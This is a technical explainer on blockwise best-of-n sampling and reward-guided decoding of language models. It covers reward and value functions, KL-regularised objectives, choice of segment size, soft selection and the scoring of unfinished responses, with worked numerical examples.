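# Blockwise best-of-n sampling and the choice of segment size in reward-guided decoding

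## Reward-guided decoding and the decision about segment size

Reward-guided decoding methods steer a language model as it generates text, without changing the model's weights. A second system scores possible continuations, and the decoding procedure favours those with high scores. One such method, blockwise best-of-n sampling, draws several short continuations from the model, appends the highest-scoring one to the text and repeats until the response ends. Whoever runs it has to decide how long each continuation should be: one token, a few dozen tokens, a sentence or a complete response. That decision affects the quality of the result, how far it departs from the model's ordinary behaviour and how much computation it takes.

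### Language models and reward models

A language model generates text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The sampler draws one token from that distribution, appends it and moves on. The probability of a complete response is therefore a product of conditional probabilities, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives as the standard factorisation:

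p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt and y is a response of T tokens. The *base model* is the frozen language model that supplies p. A *prefix* is the prompt and the part of the response accepted so far.

Ordinary sampling includes no check on whether the finished response will be any good. A *reward model* supplies one: it is a model trained to give a complete response a number for its quality. The training data are usually human choices between two responses to the same prompt. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a language model, added an output layer that produces a single number r, and fitted it so that differences in r predict the human choices:

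P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time; if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the comparisons. This loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, and Lambert still presents this approach as the canonical recipe in the September 2026 edition of his book.

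The score r is a proxy for quality, and people do not fully agree on what counts as quality. In the summarisation study, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Hard selection on such a proxy can lead to *over-optimisation*, in which the score rises while quality stalls or falls. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored only entire summaries, but a procedure that selects partway through a response needs scores for unfinished text. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) identifies inaccurate rewards on partial sequences as a cause of poor responses in reward-guided search.

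### Why steer a frozen model

The usual way to use a reward model is to retrain the language model against it with reinforcement learning. Retraining takes a lot of compute, data and time upfront, but afterwards each query needs only one response and no scoring. It also fixes one reward into the weights. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes retrained models as efficient to run but hard to reconfigure.

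Unlike retraining, steering at inference time does not require a new training run for each weighting of goals. In one experiment on small PaLM 2 models, Mudgal and colleagues found that responses grew longer as they raised a helpfulness-and-harmlessness score. Adding a length penalty to the score during decoding limited this growth but made responses somewhat less helpful. The scorer maintained its performance with larger base models, without retraining. Steering also requires less access to the base model. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) needs only the model's output probabilities, and selecting among finished samples does not require even those.

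Sampling many candidates adds delay and memory use to every query, and *From Outcomes to Processes* calls both prohibitive at large sample counts. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) points out that sampling methods also can do no better than the candidates the base model can produce. If good responses have a probability near zero, selection will rarely find one.

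### Best-of-n and drift

The simplest method of this kind, *best-of-n*, draws n complete responses independently from the base model, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest reward. Lambert notes that related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, where users pay for extra computation per query. He adds that, as of 2026, openly documented recipes for reasoning models did not commonly use a trained scoring model to choose among parallel samples.

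Best-of-n leaves the weights alone but changes the distribution of responses that users receive. The standard measure of that change is the *KL divergence* from the base distribution p to the guided distribution q:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as q puts more probability on responses that are rare under p. *Drift* is a shorter name for it.

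Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that the base model can produce only two responses, each with probability 1/2, and that the reward is 0 for one and 1 for the other. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. For n = 2 the guided probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4, so the drift is

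¼ · log(½) + ¾ · log(3/2) ≈ 0.13 nats.

For n = 4, the better response has probability 15/16 and the drift is about 0.46 nats. The drift stays below log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats for every n, because the guided distribution can at most put all its probability on the better response.

Drift is worth limiting for two practical reasons. Beirami and colleagues take a small divergence to imply that the base model has largely kept its capabilities. A reward model is also most reliable on text like its training data, which is one reason Stiennon and colleagues give for penalising divergence. But drift doesn't measure whether the responses have become better or worse. If the reward model in the two-response example had its scores reversed, best-of-4 would return the worse response 15 times in 16, and the drift would still be 0.46 nats.

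### The KL-regularised objective

Gaining reward and limiting drift pull against each other, and the usual formal statement puts both into one objective. For each prompt, choose the distribution q that maximises

E_{y∼q}[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

where β > 0 is the price of one nat of drift in units of reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used a penalty of this form to hold a retrained model near the original. The best q has an explicit form:

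q_β(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The exponential factor tilts the base distribution towards high reward, and Z(x), the sum of p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Substituting the definition of q_β into the objective turns it into

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(q ‖ q_β).

The first term does not depend on q. The divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when q = q_β, so q_β is the unique optimum.

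In the two-response example, the tilted distribution gives the better response a probability of e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.88 at β = 0.5. Best-of-2 gives it a probability of 3/4, which matches the tilted distribution at β ≈ 0.91. The match is exact because there are only two outcomes. For realistic models, Mudgal and colleagues cite theoretical work that finds best-of-n close to the tilted distribution.

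Nobody can sample from q_β directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. Retraining, best-of-n and token-level guidance are different ways to approximate it. The meaning of β varies between papers. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) multiplies the reward by β instead of dividing by it, so a large β means strong guidance there but weak guidance here.

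### The value of an unfinished response

Steering a response before it is complete requires a way to rate a prefix. The *value function* V(s) is the expected final reward if the base model continues from prefix s. For example, if 70% of responses sampled from the base model after s have reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, then V(s) = 0.7. The value of a prefix is also the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Unguided sampling therefore leaves the value unchanged on average, and guidance raises it by favouring extensions with above-average value.

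Mudgal and colleagues applied the KL-regularised objective to one token at a time, with value in place of reward. The solution has the familiar tilted form:

q(z | s) ∝ p(z | s) · exp( V(s, z) / β )

where z is the next token. This rule charges for drift token by token, and it does not in general reproduce the tilted distribution over whole responses. Take two equally likely tokens. Token A always leads to a reward of 0.5; token B leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both have a value of 0.5, so the token rule leaves them equally likely. The whole-response solution with β = 0.25 gives B a probability of about 0.79, since the responses after B include some with reward 1 and the tilt weights those heavily. The value function misses this because it assumes that guidance stops after the current token.

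In practice the value function V is unknown, so decoding uses a *scorer* instead, which is either a learned approximation of V or a reward model applied to unfinished text.

### From one token to the whole response

A *segment* is the stretch of text sampled and judged in one step, and a *block* is a segment of fixed length, M tokens. At each step, the procedure draws K *candidates* for the next segment and keeps the one with the highest score. Setting M to the full length of the response gives ordinary best-of-n, with K = n, where n is the number of whole responses sampled. Setting M = 1 means choosing after every token. At that level, guidance often reweights the probabilities of many tokens by the rule above and then samples, instead of picking the best of K sampled tokens.

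For a response of 256 tokens and four candidates per step, the range looks like this:

| Segment | Text available to the scorer | Selections | Candidates scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | prefix plus one token | 256 | 1,024 |
| Block of 32 tokens | prefix plus 32 tokens | 8 | 32 |
| Whole response | complete response | 1 | 4 |

Segment size affects the reward of the finished response, the drift from the base model, and the number of *scorer calls*. A scorer call is one evaluation of one candidate.

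Short segments allow selection to act on each part of a response separately. Suppose a response has four segments, each is good with probability 1/3 independently of the others, and the response succeeds only if all four are good. A single sample succeeds with probability 1/81, and best-of-6 on whole responses succeeds about 7% of the time. Choosing the best of six candidates for each segment in turn succeeds about 69% of the time with the same number of generated tokens. Best-of-n would need 95 complete responses to match that rate. On PaLM 2 models, Mudgal and colleagues reported similar rewards from up to ten times fewer samples with blockwise selection than with best-of-n, and Beirami and colleagues repeated the tenfold figure in 2025. Short segments also let a user start reading after M tokens, whereas with best-of-n the user must wait until every candidate is complete.

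The arithmetic makes the generous assumptions that segments are independent and that the scorer always recognises a good one. In real text, an opening that looks good may commit the response to an argument that fails later. The scorer also has to predict more when it has less text, and any mistake it accepts stays in the prefix for everything that follows. With K held fixed, shorter segments tend to increase drift from the base model because they require more selections. Whether the extra reward is worth the drift depends largely on how good the scorer is on text of that length.

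### Where the method came from

Blockwise selection combines two older lines of work, one of which is best-of-n with a learned reward model. Later papers commonly trace that method to Stiennon and colleagues and to OpenAI's 2021 work on web-assisted question answering.

The other is token-level guidance. Yang and Klein trained a classifier to predict from an unfinished prefix whether the completed text would have an attribute such as formality. Multiplying the base model's next-token probabilities by the classifier's predicted probabilities and renormalising gives, by Bayes' rule, the next-token distribution conditional on the attribute. To save computation, they considered only the 200 most likely tokens at each step. In their 2021 test, they used GPT-2 Medium as the base model to complete rhymed couplets in iambic pentameter. 44% of the guided completions met all the formal requirements,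 compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the base model alone.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, released in October 2023 and published at ICML in 2024, combined these lines of work. Mudgal and colleagues treated the prefix classifier as a special case of a learned value function and used such functions both to reweight single tokens and to choose among K sampled blocks. On helpfulness and harmlessness in dialogue, token-level guidance improved little on the retrained baselines. Blockwise selection with the same scorers did substantially better, although it did not match best-of-n. They left a fuller analysis of the trade-offs between throughput, latency and performance to later work. Research on blockwise methods has continued, with *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) among the more recent proposals.

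## How to run blockwise best-of-n

Running the procedure takes a base model that can continue any prefix, a scorer, and two settings: the number of candidates K and the block length M. The blockwise method of Mudgal and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. Set the prefix to the prompt.
2. Draw K continuations of the prefix from the base model, independently of one another. Stop each after M tokens, or sooner if it reaches the end token, the special token that closes a response.
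3. Join each candidate to the prefix and score the joined text.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest score and discard the rest.
5. Append the kept candidate to the prefix.
6. If it contains the end token, return the response. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In practice the loop also needs a length limit. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) ran it on gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google. Their dialogue experiments used M = 16, K = 16 and at most 256 tokens per response, which limits each response to 16 rounds.

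Step 4 works with any method of ranking the candidates. Son and colleagues scored each block on several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and ranked the blocks by a weighted sum of the scores. They recomputed the weights at each block to favour the objective that was doing worst. Candidates in a round are compared only with others that share their prefix, so anything that shifts all their scores equally doesn't change the choice.

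The procedure keeps only one prefix after each round, so it never goes back to a discarded block. Beirami and colleagues call the method a simple form of tree search, and Mudgal and colleagues kept the search one block deep because looking further ahead with a large model takes a lot of compute.

### A worked run

In the following invented run, the prompt is "How should I store fresh basil?", K = 3, and M = 4. Each word or punctuation mark counts as one token, and "(end)" stands for the end token. The scores estimate a final reward between 0 and 1.

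| Round | Candidate | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep it in the | 0.46 | |
| 1 | Put the stems in | 0.61 | yes |
| 1 | You should wash it | 0.38 | |
| 2 | a glass of water | 0.78 | yes |
| 2 | the fridge. (end) | 0.35 | |
| 2 | a plastic bag and | 0.42 | |
| 3 | in the fridge. | 0.49 | |
| 3 | . (end) | 0.77 | |
| 3 | somewhere warm. (end) | 0.83 | yes |

The response is "Put the stems in a glass of water somewhere warm." In round 2 one candidate completed the response, but the procedure rejected it, so generation continued. In round 3 the scorer compared two complete responses with an unfinished one.

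### When one block holds the whole response

Blockwise best-of-n is the same as ordinary best-of-n with n = K when M is at least as long as the longest response the base model can produce. Every candidate then reaches its end token in round 1, so the procedure selects once among K independent complete responses and stops.

A single block that spans the whole response matches ordinary best-of-n exactly only if the scorer ranks complete responses as the reward model does. A learned value function approximates the reward even on finished text, so it can choose a different response than the reward model would. Anyone comparing block lengths should therefore check whether the whole-response baseline used the same scorer as the short blocks. If it didn't, the results reflect the change of scorer as well as the change of length.

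### Why one-token blocks differ from tokenwise control

At the other extreme, blockwise selection with M = 1 samples K tokens from p and keeps the one with the highest value. This differs from the token-level method of Mudgal and colleagues, which is the tilted rule given earlier. That rule reweights every token in the vocabulary by exp(λ · V(s, z)), with λ = 1/β, and then samples one.

The difference shows up with a vocabulary of three tokens. Suppose that their base probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and their values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. For distinct scores, Beirami and colleagues give the probability that best-of-n returns a particular outcome y:

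F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Here F(y) is the probability that one draw from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. For the middle token with K = 4, this gives 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.53.

| Token | Base probability | Value | Best of 4 samples | Reweighting with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| c | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

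No other λ would make the last two columns agree, because matching the ratio between a and b requires λ ≈ 7 and matching the one between b and c requires λ ≈ 1.7.

Best-of-K uses only the order of the values, whereas reweighting also uses their size. If the value of c falls from 0.9 to 0.51, c still ranks highest and the best-of-4 column does not change. Under reweighting, the probability of c drops from 0.26 to 0.14. A scorer that ranks tokens well but exaggerates the gaps between them would therefore harm tokenwise control more than best-of-K.

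Best-of-K can raise a token's probability by at most a factor of K, because it can return only tokens that were among the K draws. With K = 4, a token with base probability 0.001 appears among the draws about 0.4% of the time, however high its value. Reweighting has no such limit, so a large enough λ can make that token the most likely one.

The meaning of "tokenwise" varies between papers, so it needs checking in each one. Son and colleagues use it for blocks of one token, but their algorithm still scores K sampled tokens at each step. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) treats tokenwise sampling as a separate strategy from selecting among blocks of two or four tokens.

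### Soft best-of-n

Taking the maximum is the strictest way to choose among K candidates. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a gentler alternative that draws one of the candidates z₁, …, z_K at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores:

P(keep z_k) = exp( V(s, z_k) / β ) / Σ_j exp( V(s, z_j) / β )

As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. As β grows, all candidates become equally likely to be chosen, and the result is an ordinary sample from the base model. In round 1 of the basil example, the top candidate is chosen with probability 0.76 at β = 0.1 and 0.38 at β = 1. Both K and β therefore control the strength of selection, whereas in hard selection only K does.

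With soft selection, the distribution of the kept candidate approaches the tilted distribution for that block as K grows with β fixed. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the remaining divergence in one selection by sinh²(1/(2β)) / K. With K = 16, the bound is about 0.09 nats at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 it is over 300 nats, which is too loose to be useful, because such strong tilting depends on candidates that may well not appear in 16 draws.

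When M = 1 and K grows, soft selection approaches the tokenwise reweighting rule with λ = 1/β. Hard selection approaches always taking the highest-valued token in the vocabulary, however unlikely that token is under the base model.

The reweighting rule can't be applied directly to longer blocks because there are too many to score. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ different four-token blocks. Son and colleagues derived a tilted distribution of this kind, then approximated it by keeping the best of their K samples. Sampling from a softmax over the same scores would take almost no extra compute and, with enough candidates, would come closer to the distribution they derived.

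Using soft selection throughout a response only requires replacing step 4 with the random draw. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) describes this loop for reasoning steps, joining each chosen step to the prompt before sampling the next. A related method keeps K partial responses instead of one, which delays the commitment to a single prefix. After each step, it draws K times from the softmax, with replacement, so a strong candidate can continue in several copies. As with tokenwise control, tilting each block in turn does not generally produce the tilted distribution over whole responses.

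Notation also varies. Mudgal and colleagues multiply values by λ, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* divides rewards by λ, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) multiplies the reward by β.

### Sampling temperature

Best-of-n selection only helps if the candidates differ. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so K greedy continuations of one prefix are identical. Random sampling can produce different continuations, and its *temperature* τ controls how much they vary. The sampler divides the model's raw token scores by τ before turning them into probabilities. At τ = 1, it draws from the model's own distribution. As τ approaches zero, it approaches greedy decoding, which *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes as putting all the probability on the top-scoring token.

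Suppose the model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At temperature τ = 1, four draws all produce the more likely token 41% of the time. At τ = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and all four draws produce the more likely token 78% of the time. Lower temperatures therefore waste more of the candidates, though each candidate is also less likely to contain an odd word. Many systems also use top-k or top-p sampling, which draws from a truncated version of the distribution (*Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, 2025), so selection cannot recover a token that truncation has removed.

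The simplest choice is τ = 1 without truncation, since the method of Mudgal and colleagues assumes draws from the base model itself. A team that prefers other settings can treat the adjusted sampler as its base model, but any drift it then calculates is drift from that sampler. Soft selection offers another option. Geuter and colleagues draw candidates from a smaller, faster model and correct the scores for the mismatch. In the notation used here, the corrected score is

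V(s, z) + β · log( p(z | s) / g(z | s) )

where g is the distribution that produced the candidates. The same identity holds if g is the base model at a different temperature. It requires the log-probability of each candidate under both distributions, and it cannot restore candidates to which g gives zero probability.

### Duplicates and ties

Even at τ = 1, short candidate blocks are often identical. If the next token has a probability of 0.95, all four draws with M = 1 will be that token 81% of the time, and selection has no effect in those rounds. Longer blocks are more likely to differ.

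Under hard selection, scoring each distinct candidate once saves work without changing the result. Soft selection also requires keeping track of how many times each candidate appears. If one block appears twice and another once, with equal scores, the repeated block should be selected with probability 2/3, but merging the copies would reduce that to 1/2. Replacing duplicates with fresh draws changes the method under either rule, because the K candidates are no longer independent samples. Beirami and colleagues show that the usual formula for estimating drift, which depends only on the number of samples, is accurate when duplicates are unlikely. For K = 16, this means the most probable block should have a probability far below 1/256.

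Beirami and colleagues assume in their analysis that no two responses have the same reward. Real scorers can produce ties, especially if they round their output or return only pass or fail. Most software takes the first of the tied candidates. This is harmless if candidates are listed in the order they were drawn, because the draws are independent and the order favors no particular kind of response. But if a server lists candidates in the order they finished, ties will tend to go to shorter ones. Choosing at random among tied candidates avoids this problem.

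### Candidates that end early

When a candidate reaches its end token before M tokens, sampling for that candidate should stop, and the scorer should receive only the text up to that point. Padding the candidate to full length would make the scorer evaluate text that no user will see.

A scorer that slightly overrates finished text can make responses much shorter. If the base model has a 10% chance of ending within the next block and K = 8, at least one candidate ends in 57% of rounds, and a scorer that always preferred finished candidates would end the response in any such round. A scorer with the opposite bias keeps rejecting good endings until the response reaches the length limit. Comparing the average length of guided and unguided responses is an easy way to check for either fault.

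### Blocks that cut a word or number

A fixed block ends after M tokens, even in the middle of a number. One candidate may stop after "the repair costs 1," and another after "the repair costs 90", so the scorer compares part of a number with a complete one. A value function trained on prefixes of every length has seen such fragments, but a reward model trained only on complete responses probably hasn't learned to score them accurately.

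The scorer may also divide text into tokens differently from the base model. For example, Son and colleagues paired a Gemma base model with value functions built on GPT-2, which has a different vocabulary. The program then has to turn each candidate into text for the scorer, and if a candidate ends mid-word, the partial word may become a sequence of tokens that was rare in the scorer's training data. The base model should still receive the original tokens in the next round, because converting the accepted text back into tokens can split the last word differently and change the probabilities of what follows.

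A simple fix is to let each candidate run past M tokens until it finishes the current word or number. This usually adds only a few tokens, and the candidates remain independent samples from the base model because each one's stopping point depends only on its own text. Blocks can also end at sentence boundaries, but their lengths then vary much more.

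## How to score an unfinished response

In each round of blockwise selection, the scorer ranks K candidates, most of which stop partway through a response. What the score should predict depends on how the rest of the response will be generated. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a search that commits to one prefix and returns one completion should score prefixes by the expected quality of that completion. If the base model writes the rest unaided, this expected quality is the value function V(s). If selection continues, a prefix can be worth more than V(s), because later rounds will discard some of its bad continuations.

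### Reward models on fragments

A reward model trained on complete responses estimates how good a text is as a finished reply, but choosing between unfinished candidates requires predicting how good each will be once complete. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" One candidate begins "The answer is 398." and another begins "Split 24 into 20 and 4, so". The second is useless as a reply in its unfinished form, but it is much more likely to lead to the right answer, 408.

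The usual training loss does not correct this. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu et al., 2024) proves that a reward model can minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses and still give arbitrary scores to their prefixes, because the loss does not include prefix scores. In the extreme case, a reward model scores complete responses sensibly but gives every prefix a 0. Blockwise selection with this model would choose at random among prefixes.

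The theorem concerns what training permits, and real reward models usually do better. A network that has learned to recognise rude or irrelevant replies can often recognise one from its first half. In a 2024 test on Reddit summaries, Rashid and colleagues guided GPT-2 Large one token at a time with an ordinary reward model. The average reward, measured by a separate reward model, rose from −0.11 to 1.57. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* compared the reward of each partial response with that of the finished one on 50 dialogue prompts, and the correlation rose steadily from block to block. Some of that rise is automatic, since a longer prefix contains more of the final text. The correlation can also be high because some prompts are easier than others, which doesn't show that the reward model can rank candidates sharing a prompt and a prefix, as selection requires.

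Where a segment ends also affects how accurately a reward model scores it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, found ordinary reward models more accurate on segments that end where the base model becomes uncertain about the next token than on fixed-length segments. They also observed that longer prefixes tend to receive higher scores, which favours longer candidates unless all candidates have the same length.

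A fairly cheap repair is to train the reward model on fragments as well. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in each human comparison to their first i tokens and kept the original label, which gives the loss

−log σ( r(chosen, first i tokens) − r(rejected, first i tokens) )

Many of these labels are wrong about the openings themselves, but the errors tend to average out because an opening that appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses gets no advantage. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that people prefer a response with one opening to a response with the other. This probability is based on the responses in the comparison data, so it may be wrong for a base model that would continue the openings differently.

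With greedy decoding, this extra training raised the reward on Reddit summaries from 1.57 to 2.06. On dialogue with Llama-2-7B, the average reward stayed at −0.97, while best-of-10 on whole responses reached 0.17. *From Outcomes to Processes* also trains on partial sequences and adds a second requirement, that their scores match human preferences about them. It derives both training signals from an existing reward model, without new human labels.

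*Process reward models*, which score the individual steps of a solution, can also score partial text. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* applies pretrained process reward models to fixed-length blocks without further training. Hariri and colleagues give two ways to score a prefix: adding up its step scores, or giving the whole prefix a single score. If the step scores are positive, adding them up favours candidates with more steps. Training process reward models used to require a label for each step, but *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) covers several methods that don't need these labels to be supplied. For example, FreePRM derives them from whether the final answer was correct.

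A model trained to judge whether steps are correct can still be poor at predicting how good the finished response will be. Restating the problem accurately, for example, is a correct step but brings the solution no closer. Li and colleagues add that process reward models are typically not designed to align responses with human preferences.

### Two ways to train a value function

Mudgal and colleagues approximated the value function with a separate network, V_θ, and tested two ways of training it.

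*CD-FUDGE*, which adapts the method of Yang and Klein, samples a complete response y from the base model and obtains its reward. That reward becomes the target for every prefix of y:

L_F = ½ · Σ_t ( V_θ(s_t) − r(x, y) )²

Here s_t is the prompt plus the first t tokens of y. One sampled reward is a noisy target, because other continuations of the same prefix would have received different rewards. But the average squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average target, which is the value of the prefix. This works only if the base model generated the training responses, since text from another source would train the network to predict the value of different continuations. Son and colleagues used the CD-FUDGE loss to train a separate value function for each objective.

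*CD-Q* relies on the fact that the value of a prefix is the average value of its one-token extensions:

L_Q = ½ · Σ_t ( V_θ(s_t) − v_t )²

v_t = Σ_z p(z | s_t) · V_θ(s_t, z) if the response is unfinished

v_t = r(x, y) if s_t ends with the end token

Although v_t depends on the network, each training step treats it as a fixed number. Suppose that the base model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two possible next tokens, which the network currently values at 0.5 and 0.9. The CD-Q target is then 0.66. For the same prefix, the CD-FUDGE target is the reward for the sampled response.

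CD-Q can learn from responses that the base model did not write, because the target averages over the base model's own next tokens, but training needs access to the base model's probabilities. Only the last prefix of each response has a true reward as its target. The other targets are computed from the current network's predictions, so they are only as accurate as those predictions, and information about the reward spreads back through the response one token at a time. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes learning from such self-generated targets as notoriously unstable in deep networks.

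In 2023, Mudgal and colleagues compared CD-FUDGE and CD-Q on a task where the reward was the length of the response. CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier, even for finished responses. The researchers suspected that this noise was why blockwise selection worked well with CD-Q but not with CD-FUDGE on that task. Such noise also affects which block length works best.

### Accuracy and transfer to other base models

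In 2023, Mudgal and colleagues ran a basic check of how often each scorer agreed with human choices between two complete responses. They used 1,500 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| Share of pairs ranked as people did | Reward model | CD-FUDGE | CD-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs | 0.709 | 0.629 | 0.631 |
| Training pairs | 0.804 | 0.632 | 0.624 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the value functions kept only about 60% of the reward model's advantage over chance on the test pairs. The difference between CD-FUDGE and CD-Q is far too small to be meaningful with 1,500 pairs. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to noisy training data. A change of data may also have contributed, because they trained the value functions on prompts from Reddit conversations.

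The check was also easier than the actual task, because every response was complete and the two responses in a pair usually differ more than two short continuations of one prefix do. Mudgal and colleagues call good performance on the check necessary but not sufficient. Even so, blockwise selection with these modestly accurate scorers clearly beat the unguided model, which suggests that a scorer can be useful even when it is much less accurate than a reward model.

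A value function describes the continuations of one base model. A prefix that sets up a difficult proof, for example, has a low value if a weak model has to finish it and a high value if a strong one does. In principle, a new base model therefore needs a new scorer, which Rashid and colleagues consider a drawback of controlled decoding.

The scorers transferred well in the 2023 tests. Mudgal and colleagues trained CD-Q for PaLM 2-XXS, then used it unchanged with PaLM 2-S to increase response length and with PaLM 2-XS to improve helpfulness and harmlessness. In both cases blockwise selection performed about as well as best-of-n. They also applied the scorer to a model tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. At a total drift of about 5 nats, the tuned model with K = 8 did about as well as the original model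 with K = 32. Roughly half of the tuned model's drift came from the tuning. All these models belong to one family, and the tasks were conversational, so the results are weak evidence about transfer to a very different model or to long reasoning problems.

### Which value the tilted distribution needs

Suppose that guided responses should follow the tilted distribution q_β. The probability of the next segment must then equal its conditional probability under q_β. Adding up q_β over all responses that begin with s gives

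q_β(s) = p(s) · E[ exp(r/β) | s ] / Z(x)

where the expectation is over the base model's continuations of s. Writing the same expression for s followed by a segment z and dividing one by the other removes Z(x):

q_β(z | s) = p(z | s) · E[ exp(r/β) | s, z ] / E[ exp(r/β) | s ]

The value that belongs in the exponent is therefore the *soft value*:

V_β(s) = β · log E[ exp(r/β) | s ]

q_β(z | s) ∝ p(z | s) · exp( V_β(s, z) / β )

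This is Mudgal and colleagues' rule with the soft value in place of the mean. Zhou and colleagues present it as a known result and apply it to the next token or block. If the soft values are exact, multiplying the conditional probabilities of all the segments gives the target q_β(y) wherever the cuts fall.

Take two prefixes. Prefix A always leads to a final reward of 0.6, and prefix B leads to 1 or 0 with equal chance. The mean value favours A, by 0.6 to 0.5. At β = 0.2, the soft value of A is still 0.6, but the soft value of B is

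0.2 · log( (e⁵ + e⁰) / 2 ) ≈ 0.86

If the base model is equally likely to write A or B, the tilted distribution gives B a probability of 79%. Reweighting by the mean value gives B only 38%.

The soft value is higher because it assumes that guidance will continue. Zhou and colleagues describe it as the highest expected reward achievable from a prefix after subtracting β for each nat of further drift. From B, the best policy reaches a reward of 1 more than 99% of the time, and subtracting about 0.13 for drift leaves 0.86. Blockwise selection can also benefit from further guidance. One more best-of-4 step from B fails only if all four continuations lead to 0, so it succeeds 94% of the time, provided that the outcome becomes clear within that segment and the scorer identifies it correctly. If selection stopped at B and the base model generated the rest without guidance, the expected reward would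 be 0.5, and A would be the better choice.

The mean and soft values rank candidates differently only when the candidates differ in how their possible rewards are spread. For large β, the soft value is approximately the mean plus the variance divided by 2β, so it adds a bonus for uncertainty. If every reward is either 0 or 1, the soft value is

V_β(s) = β · log( 1 + V(s) · (e^(1/β) − 1) )

which always increases with V(s). Keeping the highest-scoring candidate then gives the same choice with either value. The choice between them therefore makes no difference to hard selection when the reward is simply whether an answer is correct. It can make a difference when the reward is a graded score for helpfulness. Soft selection and tokenwise reweighting depend on the size of the scores as well as their order, so they change in both cases.

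*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead targets the reward of the best possible completion. The soft value approaches this maximum as β approaches zero, and the mean as β becomes very large. In the example, the maximum for B is 1. The method trains the score of a prefix to match the score of its best one-token extension, and alternates this with ordinary training on human comparisons. A difficulty with the maximum is that almost any opening has some excellent completion, however unlikely, and a handful of samples will rarely find it.

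### Where cascade reward sampling uses the mean

Li and colleagues accept or reject one segment at a time. In Appendix A.1 they derive their rule from the tilted distribution, starting with the exact conditional probability given above. Step (b) of the derivation replaces

E[ exp(r/β) | s ] with exp( V(s)/β )

and cites a property of value functions from soft reinforcement learning. That property holds for the soft value, but the paper defines V(s) as the mean. For prefix B at β = 0.2, the replacement reduces the weight from 74.7 to 12.2, about a sixth of the correct figure, while the weight of A does not change. Li and colleagues then substitute the reward model's score on the prefix for V(s), which is another approximation. The method may still produce good responses, but the derivation doesn't establish that they follow the tilted distribution.

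### Learning the soft value

One could train a network to predict exp(r/β) directly, but these targets become unmanageable when β is small. With β = 0.05, rewards between 0 and 1 turn into targets between 1 and about 485 million. Zhou and colleagues instead train a network to predict the distribution of final rewards. If rewards are either 0 or 1, the network predicts a single probability; otherwise, it predicts a histogram. The formula above converts the predicted distribution into the soft value, so the same network works for every β.

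Q♯ also changes how the training data are collected. Guidance produces prefixes that the base model would rarely write, and a scorer trained only on samples from the base model may be inaccurate on them. Each training response is therefore generated with guidance up to a random point, and the base model finishes it. The scorer is trained on the final reward, and the cycle repeats with the updated scorer.

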